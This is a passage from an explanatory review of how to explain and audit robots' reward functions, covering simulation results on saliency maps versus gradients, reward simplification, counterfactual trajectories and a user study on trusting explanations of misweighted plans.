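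In simulations, these comparisons helped where extra data did not. With reward functions that were weighted sums of features, accuracy stopped improving at 128 example trajectories. Adding 64 comparisons between explanations brought further gains, but the type of explanation mattered. These are the average rewards that agents earned in two of the five test tasks:

| Method | Avoiding lava that the training data never showed | Stopping for people and dogs |
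|---|---|---|
| No explanations | −7.72 | −4.19 |
| Saliency maps | −5.50 | −15.6 |
| Gradients, which keep the sign | −2.50 | −2.01 |
| True reward function | −2.50 | −2.00 |

A saliency map shows how strongly a feature affects the reward, but not whether the feature raises or lowers it. In the task with dogs, a tester who approved such maps could leave the agent worse off than with no explanations. The same could happen to an auditor who sees that collisions strongly affect the reward, but not whether collisions raise or lower it.

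Mahmud and colleagues report no tests with people, and they assume that the tester's feedback is correct. Their later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, lists guarantees that account for the critic's accuracy as future work. Booth and colleagues' experts often misjudged four numbers, so the assumption that feedback is correct needs testing.

Other tools make a learned reward function easier to inspect. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) add or remove potential-based shaping to find a simpler reward function with the same optimal policy, then plot that instead. On small grids, this recovered a plain reward for reaching the goal from versions that shaping had made unreadable. Rewards learned from preferences remained noisy even after simplification. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors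 in what the program learned, so an auditor should examine it.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a method that shows users a stretch of behaviour beside an alternative, with the reward for each. If driving straight earns 4 and swerving earns 2, the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. Wehner et al. tested such pairs on a neural network that stood in for a person. Its predictions of the reward for new trajectories improved but remained imperfect. It is not known whether people would learn as much from the pairs.

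### Audit or false assurance

An explicit reward function lets an auditor start before the robot's first trip. They can trace a bad route to a penalty of 2, raise it to 20 and rerun the planner to see whether the route improves. With a learning agent, the usual check is to train a policy on the reward function and watch how it behaves. Jenner and Gleave point out that if the policy behaves badly, the fault may lie in the reward function or in the training.

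An explanation can be faithful and add up exactly but still omit what matters. The chart for a rainy trip correctly shows why the planner prefers the outside path, but it leaves out that the parcel gets wet. A careful reader who checks every number will find nothing wrong, and may well trust the planner more than someone who has seen only the wet parcel.

Sukkerd and colleagues' study gives some evidence on this danger. With explanations, a typical participant would still approve a quarter of the misaligned plans, and average confidence on such plans was about 3.2 out of 4. But the researchers also scored each answer from −4 to +4, with confident mistakes losing the most points. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 on average, so people gained more from better judgements than they lost through misplaced confidence.

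However, the robot's objective and the participant's price list always covered the same three concerns, and only the prices differed. The study therefore supports using explanations to find wrong weights. It doesn't test whether explanations help people notice a missing component, which is the fault that is hardest to see in a chart of component values. Researchers could test this by giving participants a price for privacy while the robot plans without one and its explanation mentions only time and collisions.

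Until there is such evidence, an auditor should not treat a convincing explanation as proof that the objective is complete. The audit report should list the outcomes the auditor tested and those the planner's model cannot represent. Once the robot is in service, its operator should also keep a record of complaints that does not depend on the reward function, since a wet parcel will show up in that record but not in the planner's totals.
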